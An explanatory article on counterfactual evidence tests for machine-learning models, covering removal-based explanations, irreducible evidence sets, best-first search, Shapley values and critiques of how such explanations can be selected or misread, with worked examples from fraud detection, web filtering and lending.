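# Counterfactual evidence tests: finding which inputs drive a model's prediction by asking what it would predict without them

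## What it means to ask how a model would predict without a piece of evidence

A counterfactual evidence test is a way to explain a machine-learning model's output in a particular case. The tester removes a piece of evidence from the input, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Researchers use these tests to find out which facts a model relied on when it scored a loan application, blocked a web page or chose the audience for an advertisement. The tests are most useful for models that are too large for a person to inspect. A text classifier may have a separate variable for each of a million words, and nobody can work out why it blocked a particular page by reading a million coefficients.

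Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give the example of a fraud-detection system that flags a card payment made outside the cardholder's country of residence. If the system would not have flagged the payment without the location as evidence, the location is a natural explanation of the flag, though perhaps not the only one. The payment may also have been to a casino, which is unusual for this customer, and leaving out the type of purchase might have been enough by itself to let the payment through.

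### Features, scores and decisions

A model's inputs are called its features. In this case, they are the country, the type of purchase, and perhaps the amount and the hour. A piece of evidence is a feature, or a group of features, that a person can recognise and that may count for or against a prediction. The model uses these features to compute a score, often an estimated probability, such as the probability that the payment is fraudulent. The bank then compares the score with a threshold to decide what to do. If the score is above the threshold, the system might send the cardholder a message asking for confirmation.

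A decision can depend on more than whether a prediction passes a cut-off. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that a lender may grant credit to someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is also high. A shop may choose whom to send a promotion by multiplying one model's estimate of the probability of a purchase by another model's estimate of its size. In such systems, evidence can change one model's output considerably without changing the decision.

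Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, write the basic test as a subtraction. Let D be the full set of features, and let u be the score the model gives when it has a certain set of features to work with. The effect of feature i is then

effect of i = u(D) − u(D without i).

Suppose a bank flags every payment with a fraud score above 0.80, and one payment scores 0.92 with the foreign location and 0.35 without it. The location's effect on the score is 0.57, and removing the location also removes the flag. If the score had fallen only to 0.85, the effect would have been 0.07 and the flag would have stayed. For another payment, the score might fall from 0.82 to 0.78, a smaller effect of 0.04 that still removes the flag. An analyst can report the change in the score or the change in the decision, but the two can rank the same evidence differently.

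The effect can also be negative. If the cardholder had told the bank about a trip abroad, removing that report would raise the fraud score. Such cases are the exception because most of these systems have a default. The bank, for example, treats a payment as legitimate until there is enough evidence of fraud. Removing evidence from an ordinary payment usually changes nothing, and the only explanation for approving the payment is that there was too little evidence of fraud. Researchers therefore apply the test mainly to decisions that depart from the default.

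### A cause in the model and a cause in the world

The test supports the claim that a piece of evidence caused the model's output, but the fact it describes may have no effect outside the model. Covert and colleagues trace the test's logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike except for one circumstance. People reason similarly in everyday life when they imagine that an event hadn't happened and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual.

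*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) studied classifiers meant to keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. For one page, removing the six words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" changed the predicted class from adult to non-adult. Some adult sites open with a greeting, followed by a notice that anyone who continues confirms being an adult. "Welcome" therefore tends to occur on such pages, and the classifier had learned that association, even though a greeting does not make a page pornographic.

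Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, reach the same point from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person S knows a proposition p only if S would not believe p if p were false. Wachter and her co-authors replace this condition with one about a different fact, q: if q were false, S would not believe p. On their account, q then explains the belief, whether or not q has anything to do with p. Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The trust may well disappear if the person is not a Capricorn, even though star signs have no bearing on who is trustworthy.

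The distinction matters when people act on the result. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical job applicant who learns that mentioning Python and AI on their résumé would have changed the prediction from rejection to an interview. Adding the two words may well get the applicant past the model, but it won't improve their programming skills. The paper warns that the correlations a model learns from its training data may not match real causes, so changes that improve the prediction may be useless for the outcome people want. Sometimes the model does match reality, and then explaining the model also teaches us something about the world, as Martens and Provost note. But the removal test can't show whether the model matches reality. That requires other evidence, such as checking how adult sites word their front pages.

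### Why the test looks easy, and where the difficulty lies

This question seems much easier to answer than most causal questions. A medical researcher cannot give a drug to a patient and withhold it at the same time, so one of the two outcomes is never seen. The researcher has to rely on averages over groups of patients and on assumptions that cannot be fully checked against the data. But a trained model stays fixed while the tester varies the input, and if it is deterministic, the same input always gives the same output. The tester can therefore observe both outcomes for a single individual, as often as needed.

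Asking what a model would predict without a piece of evidence is difficult because most models need a value for every feature and cannot produce a score when one is blank. Text has a convenient solution. Martens and Provost remove a word by setting its variable to zero, the value it has in every document that lacks the word. Data about behaviour often work the same way. The University of Antwerp's *Explaining predictive models*, by Yanou Ramon and David Martens, describes a model that uses location data to predict whether someone in New York is a tourist or a citizen. Anna has visited 85 of the 50,000 places the model covers. Those 85 have the value one and all the others have zero, so removing a place from her record means changing its value from one to zero.

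Setting an applicant's income to zero doesn't remove the evidence about income, because the model then treats the applicant as earning nothing, which is strong evidence against lending. The tester needs a replacement value, such as the average income. The card payment raises the same problem. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest replacing the foreign location with the cardholder's home country. That is a sensible choice, but a home location is itself reassuring, so the test measures the effect of paying abroad rather than at home, which is narrower than the effect of knowing the location at all.

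Covert and colleagues say that a feature counts as removed only if the output no longer depends on the value it had. This rules out some common practices. Several image methods, for example, "remove" part of a picture by blurring it, but a blurred mountain is still recognisable.

### The three choices behind a removal test

Defining "absent" is one of several decisions the test requires. Covert and colleagues examined 26 published explanation methods, many of which looked unrelated, and showed that three choices specify each of them: how to remove features, which model behaviour to analyse, and how to summarise the results.

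After removing a piece of evidence, a tester often measures how the model's prediction changes for one case, but may prefer to measure the change in the loss, which is how far the prediction lies from the truth. In fraud detection, for example, the change in the fraud score shows whether a foreign location made a payment look more suspicious. If the tester knows whether the payment was fraudulent, the change in the loss shows whether the location made the model more or less accurate. Averaged over a whole dataset, the change in the loss indicates which features the model's performance depends on, but it no longer explains any single case. A tester can also track the decision itself, recording a one when it stays the same and a zero when it changes.

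Ten features can be present or missing in 1,024 combinations, so a tester needs a way to summarize their effects. The simplest summary is the leave-one-out test, which removes each piece of evidence by itself and records the change in the prediction. This can mislead, as it does in Anna's case. The model still classifies her as a tourist when either Times Square or the Dumbo neighbourhood is removed alone, but as a citizen when both are removed. A leave-one-out test on the decision would therefore give each place an effect of zero. A tester can instead look for a set of evidence whose removal reverses the decision, or compute each feature's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all the orders in which features can be added.

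The table sets out the choices for three well-known methods from the survey and, in the same terms, for the word-removal test.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, used on images | Set features to zero | Prediction for one case | Effect of removing each feature, or patch, alone |
| Permutation test | Substitute values from other cases | Loss over a dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |
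| SHAP | Average over values found in the data | Prediction for one case | Shapley value of each feature |
| Martens and Provost | Set word variables to zero | Decision on one document | A set of words that reverses the decision |

The choices are independent, so any removal procedure can be combined with any behaviour and any summary. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter version of the work, arranges the methods in a grid and notes that every empty cell is a usable method nobody had yet proposed. The same three researchers later filled in many of the cells, testing 80 methods, 68 of them new.

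One of those experiments gives a sense of how much the first choice, what "absent" means, affects the explanation. The researchers compared 30 ways of explaining the same model's predictions for the same 256 people. The model used 12 features in census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Replacing each removed feature with a fixed default (the average, or the most common category) or drawing replacements evenly from the whole range of possible values gave very different explanations from procedures that drew on the values found in the data. Those procedures largely agreed with one another, though this is a single dataset and the agreement may partly reflect weak dependencies among its features.

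### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were removing inputs to see what they contribute before they ran such tests on documents. Leo Breiman's permutation test dates from 2001, and by 2008 researchers were explaining single predictions by comparing a model's output with and without a given feature. These methods give each feature a number. *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2011), a working paper that preceded the 2014 journal article, instead explains a classification with a small set of words in the document whose joint removal changes its class. A number for each of several thousand words is of little help to a manager whose customer wants to know why a page was off limits, and even a short list of the highest numbers doesn't show which combination of words led to the decision. Scoring that many words was also impractical, since one of the leading methods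 of the time could handle about 200 variables and needed hours to do so.

Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) later introduced the term "evidence counterfactual" in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, as shorthand for asking what the model would have done without a given piece of evidence. They used it to study the pages people had liked on Facebook, and argued that it applies to any field where a person can interpret the features as evidence for or against a conclusion.

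By then "counterfactual explanation" was about to acquire a second meaning, which is now probably the better known. The standard example of Wachter and colleagues is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000, and with an income of £45,000 would have received the money. Nothing is missing in this imagined case. The income has a different value, and the method is free to choose which. It searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

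λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one and y′ is the output the person would like. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and d penalises distance from the real case. Raising the weight λ step by step pushes the output towards the target. For d they propose adding up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, so that a change counts as small where large differences between people are common.

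This freedom suits someone who wants to know what to aim for, but it makes the result depend heavily on the distance measure d. In a test on law students' predicted grades, a plain squared distance produced altered students with grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing by each feature's spread brought the averages back into a believable range. An evidence test avoids this problem because it allows each feature only two states, its actual value and a replacement the tester fixed beforehand, though the replacement can be a poor choice.

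Researchers disagree about how different the two approaches are. Wachter and colleagues considered the document work the closest to their own in machine learning, but thought its search procedure would be hard to extend to continuous quantities such as income, or to adding words as well as deleting them. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, say it is a mistake to see the framework as specific to documents, because the same definition covers income if a suitable value replaces the zero. However, Shmueli and colleagues, including Martens, credit Wachter's group with the extension to tabular data.

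The reply seems right about continuous quantities, but the point about additions still holds, at least for tests that only remove evidence. Such a test can show that Anna looks like a tourist because of Times Square and Dumbo, but not that a visit to Columbia University, which is missing from her record, might have made her look like a New Yorker. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) accept this restriction deliberately in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, because almost every feature in their data is absent for almost everyone. Anna's record contains 85 places that a test could remove and lacks 49,915 that it could add.

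## Explaining a decision by a set of evidence whose removal reverses it

Times Square and Dumbo together explain why the model classified Anna as a tourist. Martens and Provost argue that a set of evidence like this answers the question people have in mind when they ask why a system made a decision, as do Fernández-Loría and colleagues.

For example, a publisher whose page has lost its advertisements learns which words the page would have had to leave out to keep them. Anyone who can run the classifier can check this by deleting those words and running it again.

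A description of the whole model would be a poor substitute for explanations of single decisions. Martens and Provost trained a linear classifier to recognise adult content on web pages with a combined vocabulary of 73,730 words. An analyst would have to list more than 2,000 of the model's most heavily weighted words before the list contained an explanation for half of the pages it blocked. The explanations for single pages were far shorter, averaging about 15 words for the smallest set where the search found one of at most 30.

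These sets also helped to find mistakes. The model stopped classifying one harmless page as adult when the researchers removed "searches" and "airline", so a developer can see which words led to the error. People had labeled other pages "non-adult", but the explanations for those pages were full of words such as "porn" and "nude", so the labels were probably wrong.

The approach also works when a decision depends on several models, as with the shop's promotion, because it tests the final decision and doesn't need to divide the credit between the models. Fernández-Loría and colleagues built a similar system to choose which households to send a charity's appeal for donations, based on the estimated probability and size of a gift. They found six explanations for the decision about one household, all of which included the average size of its past gifts and the size of its latest one.

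### The two conditions

Let I be the case, C the decision system and c the decision it made, so that C(I) = c. For any set of features E, let I′(E) be the same case with every feature in E set to its replacement value. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define E as an explanation of the decision if and only if

C(I′(E)) ≠ c, and

C(I′(E′)) = c for every proper subset E′ of E.

A set of evidence explains a decision if removing the whole set changes the decision but removing only part of it does not. The second condition makes the set irreducible. Without it, the entire text of a blocked page would usually count as an explanation, because the classifier wouldn't block an empty page.

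### Four words and three explanations

Suppose a filter gives four words the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and flags a page when the weights of the words on it add up to at least 5. A page with all four words has a total of 10. To lift the flag, a tester has to remove words with a combined weight of at least 6, leaving a total of 4 or less, so removing one word is never enough. The table shows some of the combinations, identifying each word by its weight.

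| Words removed | Total left | Still flagged? | Irreducible set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | Yes | No |
| 4, 1 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 3, 2 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 4, 3 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 4, 2 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 4, 2, 1 | 3 | No | No, because removing 4 and 2 is enough |

The page has exactly three explanations, {4, 3}, {4, 2} and {3, 2, 1}, and all of them are true. No word belongs to all three. Removing the other three words reverses the decision even if the heaviest word stays on the page.

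The set {3, 2, 1} is irreducible because putting back any one of its words restores the flag, but it is larger than the other two sets. A set is irreducible if no smaller part of it reverses the decision, even if a different, smaller set does. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) states this formally for models with yes-or-no features. An optimal (smallest) counterfactual is always minimal (irreducible), but the reverse may not hold.

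The same is true of real cases. The adult page that Martens and Provost explained with six words, including "welcome" and "enter", has at least two other explanations of the same length. One replaces "enter" with "erotica", and the other replaces it with "kinky".

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found similar variety in a simulated lending system, which used real data from the Lending Club platform and refused applicants whose estimated probability of default was above 23%. One applicant asked for $28,000, and the refusal had six explanations. Removing the loan amount, which was $16,122 above the average, was enough by itself to reverse the decision. The other five explanations each combined the applicant's below-average income with other evidence, such as a short credit history. Two of these five differed only in whether they contained the upper or the lower end of the applicant's credit-score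 range, so the number of explanations depends partly on how the data divide the evidence. A second refused applicant had 15 explanations, and only one of them, the loan amount, was also an explanation for the first applicant's refusal.

The number of explanations can grow very quickly. If a page has 20 words of weight 1 and the filter flags any total of 11 or more, then every choice of ten words is an irreducible set, which makes 184,756 explanations. Some critics see this as a serious drawback because people tend to prefer one simple explanation. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a provider can rank the sets by a stated preference and show only one, and that several explanations give a richer picture of how the decision could have changed. This reply is convincing for the applicant with six explanations, but nobody can read 184,756, so in such cases what people learn depends on the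 ranking.

### How the search works

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, for reasons that a later section explains. Martens and Provost therefore proposed a best-first search, which always continues from the most promising removal so far. Fernández-Loría and colleagues adapted it to arbitrary replacement values. It needs a score as well as a decision, because an unchanged decision gives no hint of how close a removal came to reversing it. The procedure is as follows:

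1. Record the decision and score for the full case. Start a list of candidate sets with the empty set, meaning that nothing has been removed.
2. Take the candidate with the lowest score off the list and check the decision without that evidence.
3. If the decision is the same, make new candidates by adding each of the remaining features in turn. Discard any that contain an explanation already found, and put the others on the list with their scores.
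4. If the decision has changed, test every subset of the candidate and record the smallest one that also changes the decision.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the list is empty or after 30 rounds.

On the four-word page, the algorithm removes each word alone in the first round, leaving totals of 6, 7, 8 and 9. In the second round, it takes {4}, which leaves the lowest total, and extends it to {4, 3}, {4, 2} and {4, 1}. It records {4, 3} and {4, 2} as explanations in the next two rounds. In the fifth, it takes {4, 1}, which leaves a total of 5, so the page stays flagged. Both extensions of {4, 1} would contain a recorded explanation, so the algorithm drops them. It then returns to {3}, extends it to {3, 2}, and records {3, 2, 1} in the eighth round.

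Martens and Provost proved that for a linear model with two classes, no explanation is smaller than the first one the search finds. The search removes words one at a time, starting with the word that adds most to the model's score, which is a weighted sum. If removing the top three words does not change the decision, removing any other three will not either. The proof also covers logistic regression, because its estimated probability increases with the weighted sum.

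There is no such guarantee for nonlinear models, which are also why step 4 tests subsets. Suppose one word adds 1 point to a page's score, and two synonyms add a total of 6 points whether one or both are present. The page scores 7, and the filter flags any page that scores 5 or more. Removing one synonym alone changes nothing, so the search starts with the other word, which lowers the score to 6. It then adds the two synonyms, and the score reaches 0 with all three words gone. Testing the subsets shows that removing the two synonyms is enough, so the other word is dropped from the explanation. Martens and Provost saw no case in their experiments that needed this pruning. Testing every subset is also feasible only for fairly small sets, since a set of 30 features has more than a billion subsets.

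A more common problem is that the search stalls. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* reports that, for some nonlinear models, there were cases where no single removal changed the score, so the algorithm had to continue from a feature chosen at random. With a neural network that predicted gender from Facebook Likes, it found a set of at most 30 pages within 50 rounds for only 70% of the users whose predictions it was meant to explain. A hybrid method, which removed pages in order of their estimated importance weights, succeeded for 93%. A failed search therefore doesn't show that no explanation exists. Where all the methods in the comparison succeeded, the sets were usually short. The best-first search had a median set size of one to four features on each of the 13 datasets.

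### Searching for useful explanations

The shortest explanation can be useless to the person who receives it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack. The system might not have warned him if he were a woman, but he can't do much with that information. A longer explanation that lists daily habits would help him more.

They therefore allow the user to set a cost c(I, E) for removing each set of features. With f as the score, the search then starts with the candidates that have the highest value of

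(f(I) − f(I′(E))) / c(I, E),

which is the fall in the score per unit of cost. If the patient's sex has an infinite cost, no explanation the search selects will include it. In the four-word example, an infinite cost for the heaviest word and equal costs for the others would make {3, 2, 1} the first explanation found, although it is the longest.

The cost can also reflect how obscure a piece of evidence is. In another experiment, the researchers simulated a campaign that used people's Facebook Likes to aim an advertisement at users over 50. Many explanations contained pages that an analyst might not recognise, so the researchers gave less popular pages a higher cost. For one user, the original search produced two little-known pages, including "The Hollywood Gossip". With the costs added, it produced four: Pink Floyd, American Idol, Dancing With The Stars and The Ellen DeGeneres Show. The second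 explanation is longer but probably easier to understand.

### Why the method suits non-default decisions

If a filter does not flag an empty page, then removing every word from a flagged page reverses the decision. The smallest set of words whose removal reverses it must be irreducible, so every flagged page has at least one explanation, although it may be long and the search may not find it.

Unflagged pages have no such guarantee. A page that contains only the words with weights 3 and 1 has a total of 4, and removing words can only lower it, so the page stays unflagged. Removing evidence can reverse the default decision when some of that evidence supports the default, as with the cardholder who had reported a trip abroad. If a page contains words with weights 4, 2 and −3, its total is 3, and removing the negative word raises it to 6, so the page is flagged.

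Martens and Provost used this exception to study the 46 adult pages that their classifier had missed, and found an explanation for every one. In one case, removing "watch" and "bikini" was enough to make the classifier label the page as adult, which suggests that the model had learned to treat "bikini" as a sign of harmless content. People would learn little from applying the same procedure to a harmless page that the classifier had correctly let through, because the explanation would consist of nearly everything on the page except a few suspicious words.

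Flagged pages can be hard to explain for the opposite reason, that they contain too much evidence. With a limit of 30 words, the search found explanations for 76% of the pages that the linear classifier had correctly identified as adult and 90% of those it had wrongly called adult. The smallest sets averaged 15 words for the correctly identified pages and 9 for the misclassified ones. This difference is useful because people are more likely to ask for an explanation when a decision looks wrong.

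### When features do not correspond to actions

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) question how much such explanations help the people they concern. Their criticism covers any explanation that shows a few features and withholds the rest. This includes the "principal reasons", usually no more than four, that US law requires lenders to give when they refuse credit.

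One of their objections is that people cannot change features directly. An applicant who learns that their income was too low could ask for a raise, work more hours or find a better-paid job. A new job resets the length of employment, which the same model may use, so the applicant could earn the recommended amount and still be turned down. If the applicant waits for a raise instead, their length of employment grows in the meantime, and a smaller increase in income may be enough. Applicants also have other goals, such as a job with better health insurance, and the lender may retrain the model before they apply again.

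This objection applies especially to irreducible sets. The test holds every feature outside the set at its actual value, but the explanation includes no instruction to keep those features unchanged, so an applicant who doesn't know that length of employment matters has no reason to preserve it.

Barocas and colleagues also criticize distance measures like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed. They point out that one lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders would give the same person different advice. This criticism applies less directly to irreducible sets, which need no such measure, but the problem returns when someone has to choose between a set containing income and one containing length of employment.

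Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that costs and replacement values should depend on the purpose of the explanation. An investor who wants to know why a loan is a bad prospect may reasonably compare the applicant with the average. The applicant may learn more from a comparison with similar people whom the system would approve. The researchers tried this second comparison by predicting each feature from the applicant's other features, using a regression fitted to approved applicants. The $28,000 loan was only $123 larger than predicted, but the applicant's income was $32,568 lower. This reduced the number of explanations from six to one, which contained only income.

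Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that applicants could rank features by how easy they would be to change. This would partly answer the objection, but the lender would need to know a good deal about each applicant. Barocas and colleagues warn that collecting information about applicants' health, family and plans in order to tailor advice would seriously intrude on their privacy. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that these problems remain unsolved. Both groups call for research into what people do after they receive an explanation.

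### Who chooses the explanation

Adjusting the method to its purpose also raises the question of whose purpose it should serve. Barocas and colleagues argue that partial explanations give the decision maker a new kind of power. A lender can choose which features to show and how much to penalize changing each one. It can also choose which outcome to explain, because getting a loan at a high interest rate may require different changes from getting one at a low rate. The lender is free to explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most.

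The cost function makes this power easy to use. In the heart-attack example, an infinite cost on changing the patient's sex spares him useless advice. In a lending system, the same setting could hide from a woman that her sex had counted against her. Barocas and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation that focuses on what people can easily change may hide that the decision depended largely on their race, which they cannot change.

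Suppose the lightest of the four words is the name of a religion, which the filter should not use. It appears only in {3, 2, 1}, so a provider who shows only the shortest explanations will never reveal it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which it was often possible to pick a valid explanation that left out sensitive attributes. Checking such an explanation does not expose the selection, because removing the words does reverse the decision.

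*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that even a non-minimal counterfactual can give someone affected by a decision grounds to demand that the institution revoke it, provided that the counterfactual shows a sufficiently robust dependence on a feature the institution should not have used. But it acknowledges that the demand becomes harder to justify when several counterfactuals are true at once. In the four-word example, the provider could correctly reply that the filter would have flagged the page even without the religious word, because that word makes a difference only once the words with weights 3 and 2 have been removed.

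Showing people more explanations would help, but the number needed to examine every potentially improper feature grows exponentially with the number of such features. Companies also have reason to resist, because enough explanations would let an outsider reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues want decision makers to at least disclose how they generate explanations. For evidence sets, this disclosure would have to include the replacement values, the costs and the rule for choosing which set to show, because changing any of these can change the reasons a person receives.

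### What a set leaves out

A set of evidence doesn't show how much each of its members contributed. In *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023) give the example of a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200 who is denied a credit card, but would have received it at age 28 with a salary of $4,000. The explanation lists the two changes as if they mattered equally.

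They also cite a study in which consumers preferred importance scores to counterfactual explanations. The researchers who ran it suspected that this was due to the lack of charts for counterfactuals, so the preference may reflect presentation more than content. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that people want a set when they ask why. Fernández-Loría and colleagues defend that assumption mainly by analysing the question and working through examples, and they leave tests with users to later research. Meulemeester and colleagues propose keeping the set and giving each change in it a share of the total effect. In the credit-card example, salary receives 53.3% and age 46.7%.

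## Explaining a prediction by a weight for each piece of evidence

The shares of 53.3% and 46.7% in the credit-card example cover only the two features that a search had already picked out. A more common kind of explanation gives every feature an importance weight, a number that measures how far that feature raised or lowered the score. The best-known weights are Shapley values, which the SHAP software estimates.

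### The case for weights

Many predictions don't lead to a yes-or-no decision. A doctor may read a patient's estimated risk alongside other information, and an estate agent may use a model's price estimate as the starting point for a negotiation. Without a threshold, there is no decision for any set of evidence to reverse, but we can still ask how much the patient's blood pressure added to the estimated risk.

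When a model applies a threshold to its score, changing the threshold can change which sets of evidence explain a prediction, but it doesn't change the weights for the score. If the provider of the four-word filter raises the threshold from 5 to 8, the page's three explanations change to {4}, {3} and {2, 1}, but the words still contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A developer who wants to understand the model, rather than one particular use of it, has good reason to prefer the weights.

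Combining the weights from many individual predictions can also show how the whole model behaves. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) does this for a model that predicts from census data whether people earn more than $50,000. The combined weights show which features matter most and where one feature's effect depends on the value of another.

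Interactions like these make it hard to define a weight. On the page from the previous section, one word adds 1 point, and two synonyms add 6 points whether one or both are present. A leave-one-out test gives each synonym an effect of zero, so it accounts for only 1 of the page's 7 points. Adding the words one at a time accounts for all 7, but the first synonym added gets all 6 points and the second gets none. Nothing in the model favours one order over another, so the Shapley value averages each word's contribution over all orders, which gives each synonym 3 points and the other word 1.

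### The Shapley value

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide what its members earn together. L. S. Shapley published it in 1953 (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). Chen, Covert and their co-authors illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, the company compares its profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, then takes a weighted average of the differences. Applied to a model, the formula treats the features as employees and the score as profit.

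Let n be the number of features and u(S) the score when the model has only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ u(S with i) − u(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already there. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. With three features there are six orders. Feature i comes first in two of them, so its effect on its own counts for one third.

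SHAP defines u for an incomplete input as the average prediction given the features in S; the next section covers alternatives. With no features, u is the average prediction, so the weights explain why the prediction for this case differs from the average.

Four conditions single out the formula:

- The weights add up to the difference between the score with all the features and the score with none.
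- Two features that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal weights.
- A feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's weight is the sum of its weights for those two.

Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total meets all of them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this result to explanations. They showed that six existing methods all describe a prediction as a sum of feature effects, and that within this family only Shapley values satisfy a short list of requirements. One of these, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's weight does not fall. A weight that fell as the model came to rely more on a feature would be a poor guide to the model.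 Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit, and the people's answers agreed more closely with SHAP than with two rival methods, LIME and DeepLIFT.

The condition about sums attracts the most criticism. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", because the sum of two games often has no clear meaning. They argue that the condition suits models that add up their features and is much less helpful for others. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each with an average of zero. If their values are 10, 1 and 1, the score is 10 and each feature gets a weight of 3.33. The equal split is defensible because replacing any of the three with its average brings the score to zero, but it doesn't help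 someone decide which value to change. Adding 1 to the 10 raises the score to 11, while adding 1 to either of the others raises it to 20.

### A large weight that cannot affect the decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues object that weights answer a question about the score when people usually want to know about the decision. In their examples, three features A1, A2 and A3 all have the value 1, removing a feature sets it to 0, and the system acts if the score is at least 1. The first score is

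A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3,

which comes to 22. A3 adds nothing when it comes first in the order, 10 when it comes second and 20 when it comes last, so its Shapley value is 10. A1 adds 1 if it comes before A3 and 11 if it comes after, which averages 6, and the same goes for A2.

A3 has the largest weight, but it never changes the decision. The score reaches 1 without A3 if either A1 or A2 is present, and A3 adds nothing if both are missing. The only irreducible set is {A1, A2}.

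A defender of weights could reply that these numbers correctly explain the score, and that anyone interested in the decision should compute weights for the decision. SHAP can do this if the score is replaced with 1 when the decision is unchanged and 0 when it changes. A3 then correctly gets zero, and A1 and A2 get 0.5 each. However, the weights now depend on the threshold, so they lose one of their advantages.

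### Different rules with identical weights

Weights for the decision also don't show how many features must be removed to reverse it. The system in the example acts if A1 or A2 is present. If the score is instead A1·A2, the system acts only if both are present. The two features matter equally in this rule too, so they again get 0.5 each and A3 gets zero. But reversing the decision requires removing both features under the "or" rule and only one under the "and" rule.

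Fernández-Loría and colleagues add a more complicated score:

A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3.

The score is 1 when all three features are present and 0 when any one of them is removed, so removing A3 alone reverses the decision. A3's weight is still zero because its effects cancel in the average. It raises the score from 0 to 1 when it comes last in the order and lowers the score from 1 to 0 when it comes second.

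| The system acts if the case has | Weights of A1, A2 and A3 | Irreducible sets |
|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1, A2} |
| A1 and A2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1}, {A2} |
| All three, only A1, or only A2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1}, {A2}, {A3} |

Averaging treats interacting features evenly, but it also hides how they interact. Fernández-Loría and colleagues question why an average over orders should matter to a person facing a single decision in which all the features are present. Kumar and colleagues raise a similar doubt, based on research into how people explain things to each other. People select the comparisons that seem relevant, whereas a Shapley value combines every possible comparison in fixed proportions.

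### The same problems in real data

Fernández-Loría and colleagues looked for these effects in their simulated lending, advertising and charity systems. In the lending system, the loan amount had the largest SHAP weight for all four refused applicants they examined. Two of the four also had the same most important features by SHAP weight, but their counterfactual explanations had only the loan amount in common.

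For the applicant with 15 explanations, the researchers then computed weights for just the loan amount and income, as if the applicant could change nothing else. Both weights were 0.5, and changing either input to its average value would have reversed the refusal. The researchers then made the lender stricter by lowering the highest acceptable probability of default by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now needed both a smaller loan and a higher income, but the weights were still 0.5. So an ordinary logistic regression trained on about 50,000 real loans can produce both the "or" and "and" rules with only a small change in the threshold.

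In the charity system, the average size of a household's past gifts was part of every explanation of the decision to send the appeal, yet it had a negative weight in the model that estimated the size of the donation. The researchers attribute this to cancellation, as with A3. Part of the mismatch may arise simply because the weights explained the system's two models separately, while the sets explained the final decision.

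In the advertising example, the pages that SHAP weighted most heavily changed from run to run. The system targeted a 34-year-old user because the model put the probability that the user was over 50 at 42%, just above the threshold of 41.1%. The user had liked 64 pages, too many for SHAP to try every combination, so it estimated the weights from a sample of 4,100. In five runs, only Paul McCartney's page came in the top three every time. The researchers needed eight times as many samples to get the same top three in every run, and each run then took 21 seconds instead of 3. Their search for sets of pages whose removal would reverse the decision took a tenth of a second. It showed that removing any one of five pages, including those of Paul McCartney and Elvis Presley, would have been enough.

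They repeated the comparison with 500 users. For most of those with the largest numbers of Likes, only one page was in the top three in all five runs. This instability comes from the sampling, and more computation would estimate the Shapley values accurately, but it is still a problem for a company that wants to show users the three pages that counted most. The researchers favour sets and chose individual decisions to illustrate their argument, so their case studies show that these problems occur in real data but not how often.

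### Why the same weight can come from opposite behaviour

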